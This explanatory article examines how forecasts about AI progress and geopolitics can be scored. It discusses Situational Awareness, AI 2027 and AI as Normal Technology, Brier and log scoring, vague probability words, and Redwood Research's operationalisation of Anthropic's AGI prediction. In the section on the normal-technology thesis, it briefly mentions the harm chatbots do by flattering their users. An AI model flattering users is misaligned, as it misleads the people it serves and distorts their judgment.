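# Problems in scoring vague, conditional and self-influencing AI strategy forecasts

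## What the two camps forecast and how a forecast is scored

An AI strategy forecast is a claim about how fast artificial intelligence will advance and how states, companies and armies will respond. Two kinds drew most of the attention in 2024 and 2025. *Race forecasts* predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people can, will arrive early and that states, chiefly the United States and China, will compete over it. The label covers both authors who want their country to win and authors who fear the contest. *Normal-technology forecasts* predict that AI will spread and take effect gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

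By late 2026, several people and organisations had graded both kinds of forecast, meaning that they had judged forecasts right, wrong or still open, by whatever method. The graders disagree, partly about facts about AI. Much of their disagreement also comes from the wording of the forecasts, because hardly any of the graded claims were written in a form to which a scoring rule can be applied.

Graders most often return to three texts: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024); *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues; and *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

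### Two race forecasts

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, makes his argument in a 165-page series of essays. He extrapolates from past progress, which he counts in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). According to the abstract of his Stanford talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the computing power behind the leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add about another half. Together they give a factor of about ten a year, or ten thousand over four years. A third source of gains, which he calls "unhobbling", comes from lifting limits on what a model can do with its abilities, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. Growth of this kind took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4) in four years. Aschenbrenner expects a second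 jump of the same size, and so calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Axios' summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes a slightly more definite version, that models could by then do the work of an AI researcher.

The claims about states are in *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner writes that around 2025 or 2026 AI will bring big technology companies more than $100 billion in annual revenue and outperform people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington will turn sombre. By 2027 or 2028 AI agents will start to automate software engineering widely, and the United States will have "some form of government AGI project", with a few hundred researchers in a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He calls this claim descriptive rather than normative. He supports it with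 precedents, mainly the weeks in early 2020 when the American government went from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it, and the Manhattan Project, which began slowly, with only $6,000 at first for the physicist Enrico Fermi's research. He considers nationalisation possible, but thinks a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin is more likely.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, is a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, told first in steps of a few months and then month by month. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. It was written one period at a time and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. The story makes many dated claims. Early in 2026, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress runs 50% faster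 than it would without AI assistance. In mid-2026, China's leader begins to nationalise the country's AI research. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has annual revenue of $35 billion, AI uses 2.5% of American power capacity, and the stock market has risen 30%. In February 2027, China steals the weights (the learned parameters) of OpenBrain's best model. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", defined as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

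The forecast then has progress speeding up even more. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's material as a narrative, summarizes it in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025): AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, and most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

Alexander answers "sort of no" to the question of whether the AI 2027 team expected events to move as fast as the scenario describes. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI capabilities had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It falls after the mode when a forecaster leaves a long tail of late dates open, so a forecaster can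 honestly give both. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least this quickly. AI 2027 also allows that the climb in capabilities it describes for 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who worked on the scenario, describes a trade-off between vague statements, which are more likely to be true, and a detailed story, which supplies specific hypotheses even where a particular one is improbable. Ten independent claims with an 80% chance each will all come true only about 11% of the time. Nobody should therefore expect the whole of *AI 2027* to happen, and a grader has to decide whether to judge the whole story, its separate claims or its general speed.

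### The normal-technology forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses a causal framework, rather than a story or an extrapolation, to reach its main forecast that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. Narayanan sets out the framework in four stages in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*. First, researchers develop methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Companies then turn them into products, such as a code editor with AI in it. Early adopters learn to use the products. Finally, people and organisations adapt their habits and structures. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in the first does not necessarily speed up the last.

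The essay cites a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. It also cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor predict from such cases that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, not the most careful ones, and that the AI companies themselves, the government and the military matter most. It points to a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided that they should.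 Both sides describe much the same adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor measure hours of use, while the AI Futures Project looks at who the users are.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so people can shape the result at many points along the way. They add that the thesis is this causal framework, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it will look pretty much like the world of 2025. They decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think doing so is meaningful only within the other side's worldview.

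Some readers warmed to the essay in August 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. The essay's slow timelines do not depend on capabilities stalling, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against them. Capability results therefore matter a great deal for grading the two race forecasts but very little for grading this one.

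The essay does make two predictions about capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Where the normal-technology position was before 2025

A grader will have difficulty comparing the two camps year by year because in 2024 the race position had one long manifesto and the normal-technology position had no equivalent. A reader had to assemble the normal-technology position from scattered works by people who were not writing as a camp.

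Narayanan and Kapoor were writing a newsletter, then called *AI Snake Oil*, mostly about AI's present and near-term effects. In a 2024 post on scaling, they said there was "virtually no chance" that making models bigger would by itself lead to AGI. In another post that year, they described AI companies as shifting from building stronger models to building products. A year later, in the guide, they judged that GPT-5 fitted this description, since its main novelty for ordinary users was a switch that chose the right model automatically. In effect, they were grading their own forecast. It left much room for judgment because it gave no dates and a company can work on both products and stronger models in the same year.

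The economist Daron Acemoglu gave the most exact forecast. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He estimated that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of about 14.4% gives 0.66%. He then lowered the figure to 0.53% because the early studies of AI at work had looked at easy tasks. The forecast specifies a size and a deadline, but it will still be hard to check because statistical agencies publish total productivity growth without separating out the part that AI caused.

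Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applied the argument to world power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He concludes from the industrial revolutions that a state gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by leading the sector that invents it. This implies that the number of engineers who can put AI to use may matter more to the rivalry between the United States and China than who trains the best model. Of the theses on this side, Ding's comes closest to competing directly with Aschenbrenner's, but the process Ding describes takes decades to show a result.

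### How scoring works

A scorable forecast needs an event, a date, a source of evidence, and a probability. The first three are its *resolution criteria*, which the forecaster sets in advance and which determine whether the forecast came true. To *operationalise* a loose claim is to give it resolution criteria.

OpenBrain, which is forecast to have $35 billion of revenue in 2026, is fictional, so the grader first has to pick a real company. The forecast could then become: "OpenAI's revenue for the calendar year 2026 will be at least $35 billion, according to its first audited accounts for that year." The choice of "at least" also affects the score, because revenue of $70 billion would be a hit under this wording but a miss if the wording were "within 20% of".

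Similarly, a date in a forecast can mean *in* or *by*. In *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department begins to scale up its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that the department had already signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. If the forecast meant "by late 2026", these contracts could well count as a hit; if it meant "in late 2026", they came more than a year too early. The same team has leaned toward both readings. AI Futures Project cited the early contracts as a sign that the military was adopting AI quickly, but when Alexander reviewed a 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo, he counted American chip export controls as an error because they arrived in late 2022 rather than mid-2024.

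With the criteria fixed, scoring needs the probability. Write $q$ for the probability the forecaster stated, and $o$ for the outcome: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference,

$$B=(q-o)^2,$$

and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gave the revenue claim 70%. (The figure is invented; *AI 2027* attaches no probability to it.) If the claim comes true, the score is $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$. If it fails, the score is $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$. Someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, a useful mark to beat. Some authors add up the squares for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these numbers and changes nothing else.

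The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$L=-\ln q \ \text{ if the event happened},\qquad L=-\ln(1-q)\ \text{ if it did not}.$$

Lower logarithmic scores are also better. The same 70% forecast scores $-\ln 0.7=0.36$ if the claim comes true and $-\ln 0.3=1.20$ if it fails. The two rules differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible value of 1. The logarithmic score is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%. A forecaster who gives 100% to a claim that fails gets an infinite score, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

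Both rules are *proper*: forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the forecaster believes $p$ and states $q$, the score to expect is

$$E[B]=p(q-1)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$\phantom{E[B]}=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the square is smallest when $q=p$.

A rule that looks just as sensible can lack this property. Suppose a grader used the distance between $q$ and the outcome instead of its square. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so would expect a penalty of $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$. Claiming 100% would reduce the expected penalty to 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Ordinary commentary does too, because commentators remember who was right but not how sure they were.

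### Why one outcome settles little

A forecaster's score on a single question reflects luck as well as judgment. Alexander read *AI 2027* as a scenario with about a 20% chance. Suppose a sceptic gave the same speed of events 2%, and events turned out slower. The sceptic would have the better Brier score, 0.0004 against 0.04. But the sceptic gave the slow outcome a 98% chance and Alexander gave it 80%, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of only $0.98/0.80$, about 1.2. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now give the sceptic's forecast about a 55% chance of being the right one. A fast outcome would have been much stronger evidence, because it was ten times as probable on Alexander's view as on the sceptic's.

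Graders who want to judge the forecaster therefore look at many forecasts together and check their *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. With ten forecasts at 70%, chance alone moves the share that come true by about 14 percentage points either way (one standard error, $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/n}$ for $n$ forecasts). Reducing that to 5 points, roughly the minimum precision needed to tell whether a forecaster's "70%" means 70% or 60%, takes more than 80 forecasts. Calibration is also only part of skill, since anyone can be calibrated about coin tosses by always giving heads a 50% chance.

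Such numbers are common in forecasting tournaments, where participants answer hundreds of short questions. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. His ranking is evidence about his judgment, but it comes from questions with nearer deadlines and clearer answers than questions about the arrival of superintelligence.

Long-range AI forecasts offer no comparable supply. The best-known earlier record, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Alexander went through, contains many claims. Alexander thinks Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about social effects mostly wrong in direction, and they report that Kokotajlo conceded the second point. The claims in such an essay are also not independent. If AI progress is slower than the author assumed, dozens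 of dated events will be late together, and the dozens of apparent misses are closer to one miss counted dozens of times. A run of hits should be discounted for the same reason.

### Which parts the three texts supply

| Text | Event | Date | Source of evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Named, but loosely | Windows of one to three years | None | In words |
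| *AI 2027* | Many, often with figures, set in a fictional company | Month or part of a year | Mostly none | For the overall pace and the superhuman coder, not for most single events |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | Slow diffusion; two limits on capability | "Decades", or none | None | None |

Aschenbrenner's missing probability matters because "strikingly plausible" could mean 20% to one reader and 60% to another. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04, which is very good, while a 60% forecast gets 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

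*AI 2027* comes closest to meeting all the requirements for scoring with its forecast of a superhuman coder. It defines the event and gives probability distributions for its date. It also ties the event to an outside measurement, the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks. But it leaves the required length uncertain, and the event it forecasts is that a company develops such a system *internally*, so that company's staff would be best placed to say whether it has happened.

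Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left the table's last column empty. They write in the essay that they give little weight to probability forecasting, and in the guide that effort spent on prediction is misdirected as long as there is no good way to resolve the predictions. Their position is consistent, and it is a fair criticism of much AI forecasting. But a grader who only counts misses will find many in *AI 2027* and very few in *AI as Normal Technology*, partly because *AI 2027* makes more dated claims.

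## Claims that do not say what would make them true

In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates warned that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, and each gave different odds, from about 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the misunderstanding among Board members shook him perhaps more than their reader's misunderstanding did.

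No attack came in 1951. Kent and the Board members had all agreed to the same sentence, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, depend on the probability each of them meant by it. A member who meant 20% gets $(0.2-0)^2=0.04$, one who meant 80% gets $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$, and Kent gets 0.42.

Vagueness about the event does as much damage as vagueness about the odds. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim exactly 80%, but the claim is so loosely worded that two graders who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether it came true. The grader who counts it as true computes a score of $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$, and the grader who counts it as false computes $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$.

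A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that freely downloadable AI models will fall far behind the best ones, and a 95% chance that the best model won't be downloadable. Someone then asks for the probability that "open source fades", which could mean either. If the grader is equally likely to apply either meaning, the forecaster gets the best expected score by answering $0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.95=0.625$, which combines their forecasts about AI with a guess about how the grader will interpret the phrase.

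As a remedy, Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that set "almost certain" at about 93%, "probable" at 75%, "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. Kent also wanted a rule that "possible" should never take an adjective. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted because they liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating any, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *Def of Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA questionnaire on 41 such expressions, which found satisfactory agreement on "likely" and "probable" but none on "possible", "might" or "we believe". Policy offices consistently read lower odds into the words than intelligence analysts did, just as the Policy Planning chairman had.

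Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" has the same problem, and his confidence also shifts within a single essay. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of *Situational Awareness*, starts with that phrase. Near the end he writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", and shortly afterwards that people should take the possibility extremely seriously. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the part on security, he writes that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and later that without better security "we may well" do so. "Will" implies a probability close to 100%, while "may well" is one of the phrases Kent's poets defended.

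### Did open source fade?

The clearest case of one sentence receiving two verdicts comes from *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. Its author, who also runs a website with the same verdicts, discloses that AI probably generated more than 30% of the text. The scorecard gives its only "Wrong" to the prediction that "open source fades" and that proprietary algorithms give the United States a lasting advantage. (Open source here means models whose weights anyone can download.) Its evidence is that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models and cost a fraction as much.

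Aschenbrenner's wording in the relevant passages is less blunt than "fades". He writes in *Lock Down the Labs* that "we should expect far more divergence ahead", including between the proprietary frontier and open source models, and that a few American labs will be "way ahead". In *From GPT-4 to AGI* he writes that open source "will have a much harder time competing". If this means that open models fall far behind, the scorecard's figures show that it is false. If it means only that the very best model at any time stays proprietary, it has held up, as the scorecard's author concedes. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* quotes the "divergence" passage and takes it to mean that open source will soon be irrelevant, which is stronger than either reading. Read literally, "more divergence" is a claim about change, so a grader needs the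 gap in both mid-2024 and mid-2026 to test it, and the scorecard gives only the gap in mid-2026.

The scorecard's author gives two arguments for the broad reading. The first is that a claim should be graded on what a careful reader in 2024 would have taken it to mean, not on the reading that is easiest to defend in hindsight. The second is that Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on the broad reading, because guarding model weights like state secrets achieves little if an almost equally good model is free to download a few months later. The second argument seems better, since it ties the claim's meaning to the use Aschenbrenner made of it. A commenter objected that open models were still a long way behind and that investors clearly thought there was a moat, judging by the money going into the leading companies. The author then granted that "fade" and "no durable moat" are different propositions,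 and that a reader could reasonably call the first wrong and the second unresolved.

Aschenbrenner does supply one number that could settle part of this dispute. He expects the leading labs' secrets to be "a moat worth 10x, 100x, or more" in computing power. At the tenfold yearly growth that he extrapolates, a lag of $m$ months corresponds to a factor of

$$10^{m/12}.$$

Three months is then a factor of about 1.8, and six months about 3.2. A tenfold moat would require a lag of a year. So if the scorecard is right about the lag, the prediction fails on Aschenbrenner's own scale, and nobody has to decide what "fade" means. The same conversion shows that the scorecard sets too high a threshold for changing its verdict back to "Open". The gap would have to widen past about 18 months, a factor of about 32, for two generations of models in a row. A steady gap of 12 months would meet the lower end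 of Aschenbrenner's claim but leave it marked "Wrong".

He also attached an exception, saying that the American labs will be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". If Chinese labs caught up by stealing those secrets, the forecast did not fail, because its condition did not hold. It is less clear whether the exception covers distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The scorecard accepts the allegations of distillation as credible but counts them against Aschenbrenner, on the grounds that a lead gives little protection if competitors can copy it cheaply.

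### Rivalry or a state sprint

Aschenbrenner uses "race" both for something already happening and for something still to come. In *Lock Down the Labs* he writes "as the AGI race intensifies", which implies that it has begun, and elsewhere in the essay he refers to "the extraordinary arms race to come". *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, opens with the warning that China "isn't at all out of the game yet".

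If an arms race means that the United States and China compete for an advantage in AI, it already existed when Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He notes that Washington had been "intensely pursuing" controls on the export of computing power. Anyone at the time, including a firm sceptic about AGI, would have given this kind of rivalry a probability of nearly 100%, so the fact that it came true is no evidence that Aschenbrenner forecast better than the sceptic.

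The more demanding meaning is that the Chinese state comes to believe in AGI and sprints for it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet". Once it is, he expects it to put billions of dollars and thousands of people into stealing American secrets. He also thinks China may be able to outbuild the United States, because a 100-gigawatt computing cluster would be much easier to build there. A cluster of that size would be hard to hide, but successful espionage leaves no public trace. A grader who relies on published sources therefore can't rule out a sprint just because none is visible.

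The scorecard has no separate verdict on the arms race, which comes up only in the argument about open source. There the author suggests that cheap and widely available AI weakens the reasons for a race, and the commenter answers that open models are too far behind to make a race less urgent. They are arguing about whether a race would be rational, which is little evidence of whether states are running one. Strong Chinese models also count against the forecast that American labs would pull away, but in favour of the forecast that China would be a serious competitor. A grader who uses DeepSeek for the first verdict and leaves it out of the second will score Aschenbrenner too low.

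### Whose hundred billion dollars

Aschenbrenner forecast that big technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI around 2025 or 2026. He didn't specify whether one company has to reach that figure or all of them together, or which sales count as AI revenue. Graders usually test the forecast with a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

The June 2026 scorecard rated the forecast as behind on every available accounting. Reports from the spring put OpenAI's run rate at about $25 billion and Anthropic's at $19 billion to $20 billion, and the most generous total in an earlier evaluation was about $60 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in late August, up from $13 billion a year before. It also finds that Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025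 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which would put it above $27 billion by the end of March. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cites a single unnamed source for the claim that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If that is right, the two companies together had passed $105 billion by late August.

| What the grader counts | Annualised revenue | Over $100 billion? |
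|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone, August 2026 | over $40 billion | No |
| Anthropic alone, end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | No |
| Both, on the scorecard's spring 2026 figures | about $45 billion | No |
| Both, on the latest summer figures | over $105 billion | Yes |
| Data-centre sales of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, 2025 | $254 billion | Yes |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a big technology company in the usual sense when Aschenbrenner wrote, so a strict grader might look at Microsoft and Amazon instead. beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026) quotes the critic Ed Zitron, who puts Microsoft's AI run rate at $37 billion, over 71% of it from OpenAI, and Amazon's at $15 billion, 80% of it from Anthropic. Adding all $52 billion to the labs' own revenue would count many dollars twice, once when a customer pays OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays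 Microsoft for computing. Excluding what the two labs pay them, Microsoft and Amazon add only about $14 billion.

The chip figure comes from *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue 2025*, which also shows how widely professional estimates differ. For 2025, they range from $37 billion, from the investment firm Menlo, to $1.478 trillion, from the research company Gartner, depending on what each one includes. Gartner's figure exceeds the forecast's threshold by more than a trillion dollars, while Menlo's falls far short of it. Aschenbrenner's growth estimate was good enough that the outcome landed near the threshold, so the verdict depends on what one counts and whether one checks in June or August.

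### Which AGI

Aschenbrenner complains that many people are "downward-defining AGI" until it means little more than a very good chatbot. He defines it as a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". But he also writes that the systems he expects by 2027 will automate basically all cognitive jobs, meaning all jobs people could do remotely, and elsewhere he describes a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new employee. A system could meet the first definition in 2027 and still fall far short of automating all remote jobs. He says that automating AI research would be enough for his argument, because it would speed up everything else, so the first definition is the fairest to use.

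The scorecard's author intends to mark the AGI forecast wrong if no system has demonstrably automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by the start of 2028. This test is more lenient than Aschenbrenner's own definition, since a meaningful fraction is much less than all of it. The author had not yet decided what would count as "meaningful" and asked readers for suggestions, sensibly preferring to settle the criterion before the deadline rather than argue about it afterwards.

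In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that we won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even after the fact. They attribute this partly to the vagueness of the concept and partly to poor measurement of what AI systems are doing in the world. Better measurement could fix the second problem. The vagueness is a reason to grade forecasts on the automation of named kinds of work and leave the word "AGI" out of the verdict.

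### A thesis that is "almost tautological"

Narayanan and Kapoor's own thesis is no easier to grade. They acknowledge in the guide that it is "almost tautological in many readers' minds" and call it "a very weak claim". Anyone who accepts their four-stage causal account, which places the limits outside the technology, already holds their view. A true tautology holds whatever happens, so no event can count for or against it.

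They don't go quite that far. They remark that the opposing worldview, in which superintelligence is coming, seems just as tautological to the people who hold it. They also accept that they could be wrong, and say that if they are, they will more likely be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". But they don't give an observation that would show they were wrong. The closest they come is their plan for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for evaluating AI agents. They want it to detect when agents cross the capability thresholds for transforming a given field, and they expect such crossings to test their claims about outside barriers much more severely.

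Narayanan and Kapoor could make this a real test by adding a time limit. Suppose agents become able to do nearly all the work of an insurance office. If most insurers reorganised around them within two years, that would be strong evidence against the thesis, while a delay of twenty years would strongly support it. Without a time limit, a supporter can count any delay as confirmation. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", so if AI transformed an industry rapidly, a supporter could say that society had failed to take their advice.

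Narayanan and Kapoor's answer that 2027 will look pretty much like 2025 is also hard to score, because they write that AI's social impacts in three to five years are "anyone's guess". They point out that AI companions, and the harm chatbots can do by flattering their users, surprised most observers. One grader could treat such surprises as evidence that the world has changed, while another could credit Narayanan and Kapoor for predicting them.

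### Two predictions with many qualifiers

Their two predictions about capabilities are different because evidence can refute them. Both say only that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", one at geopolitical forecasting and the other at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The forecasting prediction specifically mentions teams with "simple automated tools". One clear counterexample would be enough to declare either prediction wrong, but neither has a deadline, so a grader can never declare either one right.

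For persuasion, the best candidate is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Both groups are surely trained humans, and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful by any ordinary standard.

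The remaining phrase, "against their own self-interest", can be read in two ways. If self-interest is purely financial, the canvassing result refutes the prediction, because people who give money away end up poorer. But many donors want to help and are glad afterwards that they gave. If self-interest includes what people value, a donation may not go against it, and a fair test would have to get people to do something they later regret. Such a test would be hard to run ethically, so the prediction may remain unrefuted only because no one has run the experiment.

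Their reason for the prediction has held up less well. They proposed that human limitations in persuasion are not great enough for AI to "blow past" human performance, as it did in chess. An AI that raises nearly three times as much money as professionals suggests that trained humans were well short of the limit, whether or not donating was in the donors' interests.

The forecasting prediction has more qualifiers and less evidence behind it. An AI system has reportedly won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Taken at face value, the win shows that an AI can beat a field of practised human forecasters, but it doesn't yet meet the terms of the prediction. A grader would have to separate the geopolitical questions from the rest, check whether luck could explain the margin, and compare the AI with a team of trained forecasters who had tools of their own. Tournament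 entrants mostly compete as individuals, so that comparison usually needs a separate experiment.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer a criticism from Scott Alexander with a reply that applies to anyone who tests these predictions one by one. Alexander had argued that evolution never selected humans for high scores in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had read their statement within his own worldview and ignored the premises before it. They think human ability comes from the tools people master, including AI, and is not fixed by biology, so progress in AI can raise the human side of the comparison too. They also think that forecasting has a fairly simple structure, and that well-trained teams with modest software can already get almost everything out of the available data.

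This correction is fair, since Alexander did attribute to them a biological ceiling they reject, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the best AI available, the AI can beat the team only when the humans make its answers worse. The original phrase, "simple automated tools", would avoid this problem if it excluded large language models, but they don't say whether it does. A grader can accept their premises and still ask them to name the tools in advance.

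### How Redwood Research made one claim gradable

A grader can sometimes repair a vague forecast before its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, does this for a forecast Anthropic made in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

Redwood Research attributes the forecast to Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and its co-founder Jack Clark, but not to the staff, many of whom may disagree. It finds the fullest definition of powerful AI in an essay by Amodei. There, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and works on its own for days or weeks. It also runs in millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as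 a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The forecast might refer to something weaker than this full description, but Anthropic's recommendations use similar wording, and Redwood Research argues that it would be pretty misleading if the company had meant less.

The next step replaces what the system *is* with what it could *do*, since nobody can observe that a model is smarter than a Nobel laureate in general. Redwood Research infers that powerful AI could:

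- fully or almost fully automate research and development in AI, advancing at least about as fast as people would;
- do the same for the remote part of scientific research at any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps without enough computing power to do all of them at once.

Redwood Research then sets the deadline for "early 2027" at the start of July 2027, and counts the forecast as clearly false if AI systems by then obviously do not seem capable of any of these things. Anthropic's wording gives no probability, so Redwood Research has to infer one. It thinks "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, but other statements by Amodei use words like "could", which sound more like 25% or above, so it settles on about 50%. Kent hoped that readers would treat "we expect" as equivalent to "probable",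 which his table put at about 75%. If the forecast fails, the penalty is 0.25 at Redwood Research's 50% and 0.56 at Kent's 75%.

Redwood Research puts the probability of the same event at about 6%, which makes the repaired forecast useful even at an uncertain 50%. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, the result favours Redwood Research over Anthropic by a factor of $0.94/0.50$, or about 1.9. If it does arrive in time, the result favours Anthropic by a factor of $0.50/0.06$, or about 8.3. Both sides know before the deadline how much each outcome should change the view of an observer who trusted them equally.

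To avoid waiting until 2027, Redwood Research also works backwards to a series of milestones. It compresses the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length, so that research engineers work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and research engineering is fully automated by December 2026. These milestones are Redwood's guesses at what Anthropic ought to expect. Anthropic never endorsed them, so a missed milestone is weaker evidence against the company than a missed forecast of its own would be.

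Redwood Research's more precise wording may differ from what the forecaster meant. A model could make discoveries worthy of several Nobel Prizes, and so match much of Amodei's description, but fail the third test because it is too unreliable to run an ordinary office. Or it might automate AI research and do little for biology. The new wording specifies when the forecast is clearly false, but graders would still disagree about a system that passed one test and failed two. Redwood Research also recognises that it may have misread the forecast, and asks to be corrected. Until Anthropic accepts the new wording, any verdict applies only to Redwood Research's version.

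A forecast can also be made so precise that it no longer covers what people care about. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research thinks this did not come true, but objects more to the measure. At the time, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet they reported that it sped them up by only 20% to 40%. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the share of code exactly and still been badly wrong about the speedup. The scorecard acknowledges a related bias. Because the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, any scorecard favours numerical predictions over the strategic claims that may matter more.

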